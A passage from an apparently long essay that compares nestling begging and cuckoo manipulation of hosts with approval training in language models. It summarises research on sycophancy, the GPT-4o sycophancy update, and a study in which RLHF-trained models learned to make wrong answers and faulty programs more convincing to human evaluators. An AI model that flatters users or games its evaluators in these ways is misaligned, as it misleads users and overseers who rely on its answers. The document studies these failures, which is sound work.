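Begging could be honest even if it turned out to have no downside for hungry chicks, as long as a full chick would lose more than it gained by begging like a hungry one. For example, Parejo-Pulido and colleagues suggest that vigorous begging might interrupt a full chick's sleep after a meal or reduce the blood flow to its gut. A hungry chick would avoid both problems.

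This is difficult to test because full chicks do not willingly beg. Drugs can make chicks beg more, but they may also affect the traits that researchers want to measure. Laboratory experiments leave out harm to siblings and the danger of predators, and they usually hold food constant, which removes the benefit of begging from the comparison. The shrike experiment came closer by increasing both begging and food, but it did not compare hungry chicks with full ones or establish whether faster growth is worth a weaker immune response.

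Parejo-Pulido and colleagues' result is consistent with the trade-off theory, as they say, but a large cost would have been too, since *D* can take any value. Finding that begging has only a small cost is therefore evidence against the handicap principle, but only weak evidence for the trade-off theory. Better evidence would be a chick that did worse overall when it begged beyond its need and received the extra food.

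### The trade-off a language model faces

A policy needs no more computation to write "certainly" in a wrong answer than in a right one, and it can praise a bad essay as easily as a good one. As the Sidney game showed, a feature that takes the same effort and earns the same reward in every answer cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

A long answer with pages of working takes more computation than a short one, but the extra computation isn't evidence that the answer is right if a policy can produce pages of faulty working with the same amount. A reader may still take the effort as a sign of care.

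Some features that please people have a drawback. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more likely to go along with users' false beliefs. This looks like a trade-off that might limit how ingratiating a policy becomes.

Whether a loss deters exaggeration depends on who bears it. If begging weakens a chick's immune system, the chick is more likely to die whether or not its parent notices. An error in a model's answer harms the reader, but it reduces the model's reward only if the evaluator detects it. Suppose a warmer manner adds 5 points to the average score of an answer and introduces an error into one answer in ten, and the evaluator deducts 80 points for each error it notices.

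| Share of new errors the evaluator notices | Average gain from warmth | Average loss from errors | Net effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Half | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| None | 5 | 0 | +5 |

In this invented example, training favours the warmer manner unless the evaluator notices more than about 62% of the new errors. Readers get the same number of wrong answers in every row.

Warmth would not become a sign of accuracy even if the evaluator noticed every error. The evaluator would deduct the same 80 points for a wrong answer whether it was warm or cold, so the policy would have no incentive to be warmer when it was right.

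## Learning to beg and learning to please raters

Godfray's and Maynard Smith's models describe signals that natural selection shapes over many generations. Some AI researchers object that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning. Evolution shapes the genes that build an animal's brain, including its reward circuits, but the animal then learns from whatever it encounters. A developer, by contrast, chooses the training material and decides which outputs to reward. These researchers prefer to compare training with learning within a lifetime. Someone who eats ice cream and enjoys it becomes more likely to eat it again, much as a policy becomes more likely to repeat an answer that scored well.

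Others reply that evolution is still worth comparing with training, because training a language model also consists of a huge number of small changes made without foresight, and the finished model, like a newborn animal, has to cope with situations it has never met.

The objection matters because signalling theory mostly describes equilibria, which selection and learning reach in different ways. Selection can favour a better way of begging because chicks with different genes beg differently, but a chick that learns has to try the better way itself. Begging is a useful case because chicks both inherit a tendency to beg harder when hungry and learn from experience how hard they need to beg.

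### Chicks learn what pays

Kedar, Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues (2000), in *Experimental evidence for offspring learning in parent-offspring communication*, hand-reared two groups of house sparrow chicks on the same amount of food each day. They fed one group for low-intensity begging and the other only for long, intense begging. Both groups grew at the same rate and ended up in similar condition. In standard tests at equal levels of need, the chicks that had been fed only for long, intense begging begged harder. Chicks adjusted their begging within a few hours.

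The researchers also observed natural nests, where hungry chicks' postures correlated with the average posture they had held when fed in the past. This is consistent with learning, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a chick that always stretches high will have been stretching high when its parents fed it, even if it learned nothing.

Rodríguez-Gironés, Zúñiga and Redondo (2002), in *Feeding experience and relative size modify the begging strategies of nestlings*, repeated the test with 52 magpies and 12 great spotted cuckoos. They housed the chicks in same-species pairs, with one chick on average 23 g heavier than the other. Each chick got a portion of food every hour for 14 hours a day. The researchers visited the nest one to four times an hour and prompted both chicks to beg at every visit. One chick got nearly all of its portion at the first visit of the hour, and the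 other got its portion at the last. The chick fed at the last visit had to beg at 33 visits a day to get 14 meals.

Every evening for three days, the researchers fed both chicks at once and then filmed their begging 30, 60 and 150 minutes later. Magpies on the harder schedule begged for longer, but the effect depended on size. A larger chick on the harder schedule begged more than its nestmate, while a smaller chick on that schedule begged about as much as its nestmate. The cuckoos showed the same pattern and begged for longer than the magpies, but the researchers called the cuckoo results "merely indicative" because they had only six pairs.

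The schedules also affected how fast the magpies grew, so some chicks might have begged more because they needed more food. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues checked, and found that size, food intake and condition did not explain how long chicks begged. Unlike the sparrow study, this experiment rewarded persistence over several visits rather than a particular intensity of begging.

Some changes in begging are probably too fast to reflect a change in a chick's nutritional state. In an earlier experiment that Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues describe, yellow-headed blackbird chicks changed how they begged within an hour of being moved from a nest where they were the largest to one where they were the smallest, or the reverse. These chicks may simply have been responding to how hard their new nestmates begged.

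Learning weakens the link between begging and need. A parent can't tell from posture alone whether a chick is hungry or has had to beg hard in the past, and Kedar and colleagues suggest that parents may need to filter out such differences. But if small chicks everywhere learn under similar conditions, and so do large ones, a parent that takes size into account can still work out which chick is hungrier. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues leave open whether parents do this in the wild.

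The same problem arises with a model's tone. "Certainly" means less from a model whose raters rewarded boldness than from one whose raters penalised it, and a reader who switches between models may not know which of these each model's raters did.

### Genes, imitation and reward

Dor and Lotem (2009), in *Heritability of Nestling Begging Intensity in the House Sparrow (Passer domesticus)*, found that growing up in the same nest made chicks' begging much more alike than shared genes did. They used artificial selection, comparisons between siblings and records from four generations of captive sparrows that they had moved between nests. They suggest that begging probably evolves through the mechanisms by which chicks adjust to their surroundings. This is close to the critics' own view, in which evolution produces chicks that can learn and experience then shapes how they beg. Selection may still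 have shaped begging despite its low heritability, because strong selection tends to use up the genetic variation it acts on.

Experience also affects the sound of begging. Villain, Boucaud and colleagues (2015), in *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata)*, gave 52 zebra finch chicks to either zebra finch or Bengalese finch foster parents. The chicks raised by Bengalese finches developed higher-pitched calls with a narrower range of frequencies, as Bengalese finch calls have. The difference was larger in males, and growth rates did not explain it.

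The chicks may have learned by reinforcement, if their foster parents fed them more readily when they made the right sort of call. But the two groups lived in separate, soundproofed rooms, so each chick heard only its foster species and could have been imitating what it heard. Developers train models with both kinds of learning, imitation first and then reinforcement.

Chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian brood parasite, usually grow up with superb fairy-wrens and sound like fairy-wren chicks. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, chicks that researchers moved to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills gradually changed the length and frequency range of their calls until they sounded very like young thornbills. Imitation is a less likely explanation here, because young cuckoos of various species throw out the host's eggs or chicks, which leaves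 them with no nestmates to copy. Villain and colleagues note that the host parents' responses seem to shape the calls. If so, a cuckoo chick must vary its calls enough to come across ones that work.

### Stuck at full stretch

If chicks learn to beg harder when only hard begging works, parents might be able to teach them to beg less by rewarding only quiet begging. Grodzinski, Erev and Lotem (2008) tested this in three experiments with pairs of house sparrow chicks, reported in *Can hungry nestlings be trained to reduce their begging?*

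In two of them, they rewarded the chicks mainly or only for low postures. The chicks would have eaten better by begging less, but they did not lower their begging. Hunger kept them at high postures, so they never found out that low ones would have worked.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers rewarded any begging posture with food. Once a chick had eaten, it was less hungry and naturally begged with a lower posture, which also brought food. After this experience, chicks begged less, whereas rewarding only restrained begging had failed to teach them restraint. Grodzinski and colleagues concluded that parents are unlikely to quieten their young by ignoring them, but that feeding them promptly might help.

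In reinforcement learning, this is a failure of exploration. A learner can only compare the rewards of actions it has tried. If a hungry chick uses a low posture once in every 100 displays, there is about a 60% chance that its next 50 displays will not include one. During those displays, whether a low posture would earn one mouthful or ten can't affect what the chick learns. Withholding food for high postures also leaves the chick hungrier, and hungrier chicks stretch higher, so the punishment encourages the postures it is meant to discourage.

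### Early findings on sycophancy

Researchers have mostly studied learned approval-seeking in language models as sycophancy, where the model fits its answer to what the user already believes or wants to hear. A model can also win approval by making wrong answers more convincing.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy in five AI assistants. In some tests the user suggested a wrong answer with the question, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. The researchers also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

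Those assistants are long out of date, but the finding about preferences suggested that approval training itself might cause sycophancy. It did not settle the matter, because raters' slight preference for agreement might have little effect on the trained model, or training might turn it into a strong habit.

### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the conditions under which training makes a policy more sycophantic. If a user states a false belief in a prompt, and every answer either agrees with it or corrects it, the original model agrees with some probability *p*.

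At the optimum of the RLHF objective, training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As before, *r* is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty. The probability of agreement changes by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *m*,

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the original model's agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the average over its correcting answers, and *m* is the average over all of them. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

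If the penalty is large, so that training changes little, this depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. If the penalty is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. In an invented example, the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 4.

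| Penalty β | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 26.6% |
| 2 | 25.5% |
| 1 | 36.7% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% |

Agreeing answers score much lower on average than corrections (0.2 against 1), so light training makes the policy less sycophantic. Stronger training on the same reward makes the policy far more sycophantic, because it favors the charming agreeing answers, which score highest. A developer who tested the policy only after light training would think the reward was fixing the problem.

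Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward model's scores back to the raters' preferences. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either kind. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are above zero.

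The kind of answer that wins more often can still get the lower average score if raters prefer it only mildly in most comparisons and almost always reject it in a few. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, and in the tenth, where the error is glaring, they choose the correction 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score.

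Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and corrections scored higher on most of the rest.

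They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement raised the reward score, and less sycophantic on the others. This is partly a consistency check, since they used reward scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers. But a model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version trained only on examples.

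By the same mathematics, the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is to deduct β log(*m*₁/*m*₀) from the score of each agreeing answer, or nothing if *m*₁ is smaller than *m*₀. In the example with β = 1, deducting 0.30 would keep agreement at 30%. But the deduction should apply only when the user is wrong, so it requires a way to tell when that is the case and to detect agreement that an answer only implies.

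### What raters and rubrics reward

How strongly raters favour agreement depends on who they are and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. They used a language model to score how far each answer validated the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved validation. They measured the preference for agreement as the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

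| Preference data | Who judged | All comparisons | False moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public trying out models | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

In all three collections, ties were the most common result. Agreement often did best when the user was right, which is not a problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. But they point out that a model trained mostly on users who are right might still learn that agreement earns reward, and so also agree with users who are wrong.

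The researchers did not train a model on these preferences, so the small averages do not rule out a large effect after training. Shapira and colleagues' formula shows that heavy optimisation can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

The large figure for Chatbot Arena also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that training on ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves will produce more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent raters. A person with a mistaken belief may well prefer the answer that agrees with it. But the three collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not test the conjecture.

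Automated judges can also reward agreement without anyone intending it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps. For each of 20 values, one copy trained under a rubric that emphasised the value and another under a rubric that favoured its opposite. They measured how often the copies agreed inappropriately, meaning they failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rate averaged 39.9% under the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% under the opposite ones. It was higher under the emphasising rubric for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points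 at step 10 to 3 at step 1,000.

The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values they picked at random, the difference went in both directions. The experiment shows how a well-meant rubric can teach agreement, but not how often this happens in practice.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product. The company finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

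OpenAI published a short first explanation on 29 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also made clear that OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to shape its models.

In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said that each change in the update, including the reward based on users' clicks, had looked beneficial on its own. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

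A reward that mixes two signals can change direction in this way even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a false belief 2 points below correction, and users' clicks score it 3 points above. Training then discourages agreement while clicks make up less than 40% of the mixture, and encourages it once they make up more. A developer could raise the share of clicks several times without encouraging agreement, and then do so with one more small increase.

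Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users like being agreed with, a more sycophantic model will do better on these measures.

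Neither account describes an experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so the episode doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed. It is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, and ChatGPT users do rate answers to their own prompts.

### How sycophantic newer models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models on 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones such as GPT-4o. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models near the low end. These figures may not apply to the newer models developers have released since.

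The models agreed more with users whose messages suggested they were closed to disagreement. The average rate was 34.2% for these users, 16.6% for those who seemed moderately open and 14.0% for those who seemed most open. The models may therefore be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

Placing a one-paragraph profile that matched the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the rate, while earlier conversation with a persona raised it by about 2 points, even when the persona was not the user's.

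The models were not trained between these conditions. Each responded differently because its surroundings had changed, as a blackbird chick does in a new nest. A model can therefore seem restrained when tested without a user profile and become more agreeable in a product that remembers its users. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had mentioned cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The profiles in this study were synthetic, so the average rise of 7 points may not match the effect of real users' data.

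The lowest rate suggests that a developer can almost eliminate sycophancy, at least in replies to single messages like these. The study does not show how, because it compared finished products without examining how they were trained. Later training had not removed the problem across the industry, since other models in the same test still agreed inappropriately in a large share of their answers.

Sycophancy rates from different studies are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies they reviewed checked whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Some tests also fail to separate sycophancy from other behavior. A model that drops a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" may be deferring to the user, or it may tend to change its answers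 after any follow-up question.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid a common mistake by not counting agreement with a user who is right. Their automated grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples, but three of the researchers supplied those labels, so the check does not show how ordinary users would judge the same answers.

### Do models share the sparrows' difficulty?

The sparrows' trap also appears in Shapira and colleagues' formula. The change in behaviour is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the original model always agrees with the user. Training cannot reinforce a correction that the model never produces, however highly the reward model would score it.

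Very rare corrections have almost the same problem. Suppose a developer draws four answers to each of 500 questions, 2,000 in all. If the policy corrects the user in one answer in 20, training can reinforce about 100 corrections. If it does so in one in 10,000, there will probably be none to reinforce. The algorithm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used scores each answer relative to others for the same question. If all the answers to a question agree with the user and get the same low score, the policy learns nothing from that question.

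The experiments do not show models getting stuck like this. When Shapira and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy fell on questions where corrections earned a higher reward, so the model must already have been producing some corrections.

The rubric experiment contains a hint of the sparrows' asymmetry. A neutral rubric led to a 37.9% rate of inappropriate agreement. Rubrics that emphasised particular values raised that rate by 2 percentage points, while rubrics that rewarded the opposite of those values lowered it by only 1. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy when emphasised, and rewarding the opposite of supportiveness is not the same as rewarding corrections. They also did not report how often the policy tried to correct users during training, so a lack of exploration is only one possible explanation for the asymmetry.

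Developers can also escape the trap in ways that parents cannot. Shapira and colleagues got 64 corrections for each question by instructing a model to write them. A developer can train a policy to imitate such answers before rewarding it for producing its own, whereas a sparrow cannot show a hungry chick what it would get for a low posture. If training goes badly wrong, a developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did.

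The sparrows' difficulty therefore has a clear counterpart in the mathematics of training, but these studies do not measure it in language models. A direct test would record how often the policy corrected users on each question before training, then reward only corrections. The policy would have the same problem as the sparrows if it improved on questions where corrections had been uncommon, but did not improve on those where they had been almost absent until it saw examples of them.

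## Manipulation of a fixed response rule

House sparrow parents may waste some food on a chick that has learned to beg too hard, but they still benefit overall from responding to its begging, because the chick carries their genes. A reed warbler gains nothing by feeding a young cuckoo. The cuckoo's begging is manipulation, meaning that it gets a response that benefits the signaller but that the receiver would do better not to give.

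By this definition, exaggeration is not manipulation if the receiver corrects for it. A receiver's costly mistake is also not manipulation if no signaller gains from it, as when a warbler throws out one of its own eggs. Manipulation does not require an intention to deceive.

### Why a receiver keeps a rule that parasites exploit

A female common cuckoo removes one egg from another bird's nest and lays her own in its place. Her chick hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes out the other eggs and any chicks. The foster parents then feed it for about five weeks, and it grows to six times their weight.

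Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, uses a calculation to show why reed warblers might do best to accept cuckoo eggs. The cuckoo's egg resembles the warbler's own, so a warbler that tries to reject it picks the wrong egg about 30% of the time. Even when it picks the right one, it breaks half an egg of its own on average. The table gives the average number of its own eggs that a warbler raises young from.

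| Warbler's rule | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject the egg that looks odd | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejecting is the better rule only if cuckoos lay in more than about 19% of nests. Across Britain they laid in about 6%, and at that rate a warbler that accepts ends up with an average of 3.76 eggs, compared with 3.49 for one that rejects. But the better rule can change from year to year. On Davies's study sites, cuckoos laid in 22% of nests in 1985 and 9% in 1986.

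It is harder to explain why warblers accept the chick, which looks nothing like their own young. Arnon Lotem argued that warblers feed any chick in the nest because learning to recognise their own would be too risky. A warbler whose first brood was a lone cuckoo would learn the wrong appearance and then reject its own young for the rest of its life.

Alternatively, hosts may not have had time yet to evolve a better rule. Davies finds good evidence of such delays among birds that cowbirds have only recently begun to exploit, and expects both explanations to apply in nature. In an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, Rebecca Kilner, who worked with Davies on cuckoo begging, said that some Australian hosts reject cuckoo chicks and that biologists still did not know exactly why reed warblers don't.

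### A chick that calls like a brood

A lone cuckoo chick needs about as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers, but it has only one mouth to display. Warbler parents judge how much food to bring by what they see and hear. In 1998 Davies, Kilner and David Noble published experiments on how the cuckoo compensates for displaying fewer mouths.

The researchers first tested whether a cuckoo chick's size was enough to explain how often warblers fed it. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed this chick less often than they fed a cuckoo, and about as often as they fed a single chick of their own.

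The researchers then placed a loudspeaker beside the nest. When it played the calls of a cuckoo, the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they would feed a cuckoo, and the calls of a warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the warblers weren't just reacting to extra noise, the researchers also played recordings at ordinary warbler nests. The calls of a cuckoo or a brood increased feeding there, but the calls of one warbler chick did not.

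The cuckoo called about 5.6 times a second, a warbler brood 3.6 times, and a blackbird or thrush about once. To see how rapid calling can make up for missing mouths, suppose that parents score the display by adding one point for each open mouth and 1.5 points for each call per second.

| In the nest | Open mouths | Calls per second | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reed warblers | 4 | 3.6 | 9.4 |
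| One cuckoo | 1 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| One blackbird or thrush | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| One blackbird or thrush, with cuckoo recording | 1 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

This rule is invented. The first two rows are equal only because the weight is set to 1.5, and the sum ignores the size of each mouth. But the rule fits the experiment's main result, in which adding a recording turned a poorly fed chick into a well-fed one.

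Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested other explanations for the rapid calls. They found that the calls vary with hunger and serve only to obtain food, not to stop the warblers from rejecting the cuckoo. Greater need alone doesn't explain why the cuckoo calls faster than a brood, since it grows at a similar rate to four warblers combined. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999), published in *Nature*, explained how the warblers' own begging signals work and how the cuckoo exploits them. Kilner told Sridhar that the team had wondered whether cuckoos had some special trick, and found that they "just tap into the existing rules".

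In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the cuckoo's bright red mouth, once a popular candidate for this kind of manipulation. They artificially reddened the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks, and the parents gave these chicks no more food than others.

Lotem suggested that ordinary chicks don't use rapid calling, even though it works so well, because a chick in a brood of four would bear the whole burden of calling and share the food, whereas a lone cuckoo eats everything its calls bring in. Tomás Redondo replied in *Manipulative begging by parasitic cuckoo nestlings and paradoxical host behaviour* that this cannot explain the great spotted cuckoo, which shares food with magpie chicks of similar size but still begs much harder than they do. He attributed the difference mainly to relatedness. Lotem accepted that unrelated chicks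 should beg more, but pointed out that the theory does not predict how much more, which leaves room for other causes.

Even an unrelated chick may do badly by begging for too much. Hosts can work harder for a short time if researchers add chicks to the nest, but they may be unable to keep it up, and the cuckoo depends on them for weeks. Davies suggests this may be why warblers feed a lone cuckoo only about as often as an average brood. In Dutch meadow pipit nests, cuckoos got fewer feeds an hour than pipit broods.

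### Extra mouths, false and real

The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species, also ends up alone in the nest. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes how the chick displays a patch of skin on its wing when a foster parent brings food. The patch is the colour of the inside of its mouth, so the parent seems to face more than one hungry chick. When the researchers covered the patches with black paint, the chicks got less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The patches do not look much like mouths to people, but the nest is fairly dark.

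The patch may look different to a bird. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* uses a model of bird vision to compare the begging colours of the hawk-cuckoo and its host, the red-flanked bluetail. It notes that earlier experiments on mouth colour did not account for bird vision, so the negative result for red mouths may not be final.

Cowbirds usually leave their nestmates alive. Kilner's later field experiments suggest that this is because the host's young help attract more food to the nest, and the cowbird can take a large share of it. A common cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that it would probably starve if it had to share.

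These methods depend on the rules of particular hosts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings*, played cuckoo calls beside the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos rarely use swallow nests. Males fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or swallow calls, although the team had expected the swallows to bring more food. Females also fed less often when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers, but showed no clear response to a cuckoo raised by swallows. The recording of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from a single chick, and the cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow ones. In other experiments, parasites' calls did increase feeding by birds that don't normally raise them, including great tits that heard shiny cowbirds.

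When researchers played cuckoo calls to great reed warblers, the birds visited the nest more often but did not deliver a greater volume of food.

### Parasites that beg no harder than other chicks

If relatedness were the main limit on begging, parasites should beg harder than other chicks under the same conditions. *The exaggerated begging behaviour of an obligate avian brood parasite* (Rivers, Blundell and colleagues, 2013) compared cowbirds with red-winged blackbirds in foster nests and found no such difference. The researchers placed some chicks alone in vireo nests and others with two dickcissel chicks. On the fifth day after hatching, they fed each chick well, then tapped the nest every 10 minutes for an hour and a half to make the chick beg.

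The two species started begging equally quickly and reached similar postures. The blackbirds called more loudly. In dickcissel nests, they also called more often, about 21 times in 15 seconds compared with 7 for the cowbirds. But each cowbird call lasted about four times as long, so the cowbirds did not spend less time calling.

The comparison was not entirely fair, because blackbirds in vireo nests weighed 28% less than those raised by their own parents, and poor condition may have made them beg harder. Competition in blackbird nests is also fierce. In addition, about three quarters of the cowbirds at this site shared a nest with another cowbird, often a full sibling. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a parasite need not beg unusually hard, but weaker evidence that relatedness has no effect.

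Harder begging does not guarantee more food either. In *Begging and short-term need in cowbird nestlings*, Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) put one cowbird and one host chick in each nest. Shiny cowbirds begged harder than the thrushes beside them but got only 37% of the feeds, while brown-headed cowbirds begged no harder than the yellow warblers beside them and got 61%. Relative size may explain these results better than begging, since thrushes are larger than shiny cowbirds and yellow warblers are much smaller than brown-headed ones. Dearborn and Lichtenstein's review, *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds*, concludes that cowbirds do not always manipulate their hosts successfully.

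Most of these parasites also beg harder when they are hungrier. In Lichtenstein and Dearborn's experiment, thrush parents made 8.3 trips an hour if one chick had missed its meals and 4.8 if the researchers had just fed it. For yellow warblers, the rates were 12.9 and 6.6. The rates did not depend on whether the hungry chick was the cowbird or the parents' own. Great spotted cuckoos may be an exception, because Redondo reports that they beg hard whether or not they need food.

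A parasite's begging can therefore be both informative and manipulative. The warbler learns something true about the cuckoo's hunger but does not benefit from acting on it, so the begging is not an honest signal, however closely it tracks hunger.

### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary approval training could make wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks for which they knew the correct results and two small models with 7 billion parameters each.

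In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models. One was fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The other was fitted to people's judgements of arguments about such passages.

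In the programming task, the model wrote programs to solve puzzles, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test (34 on average). There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs and found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle.

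The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten for each program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after approval training without knowing which was which.

Training barely improved accuracy in any of the three cases, but it made people approve more outputs and judge them less accurately. The last column below covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

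| Source of reward | Change in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The changes in approval and error rate show how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. People make an error when they approve a wrong output or reject a right one. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the rise in approved wrong outputs equals half the sum of those two changes. For programming, this is about 14 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, about 8 of the 9 extra points went to wrong answers. With the other reading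 reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right ones fell by about 5.

People could often tell when the original reading model was wrong, because it argued for one answer and then drifted towards the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. The trained programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, and its wrong programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the original model's program. The original model often failed at least one of the evaluator's tests at the first attempt.

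The policy learned to satisfy a substitute for these evaluators' judgements, without ever training on the judgements themselves, and what it learned also worked on real people. For programming, the substitute was passing the two easiest tests, which had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdict and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

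Wen and colleagues also checked other explanations for the rise in evaluators' errors. People did not try less hard after the model was trained, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. The rise did not come from a few gullible people either, since error rates went up for at least 71% of evaluators in each case. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to be the cause.

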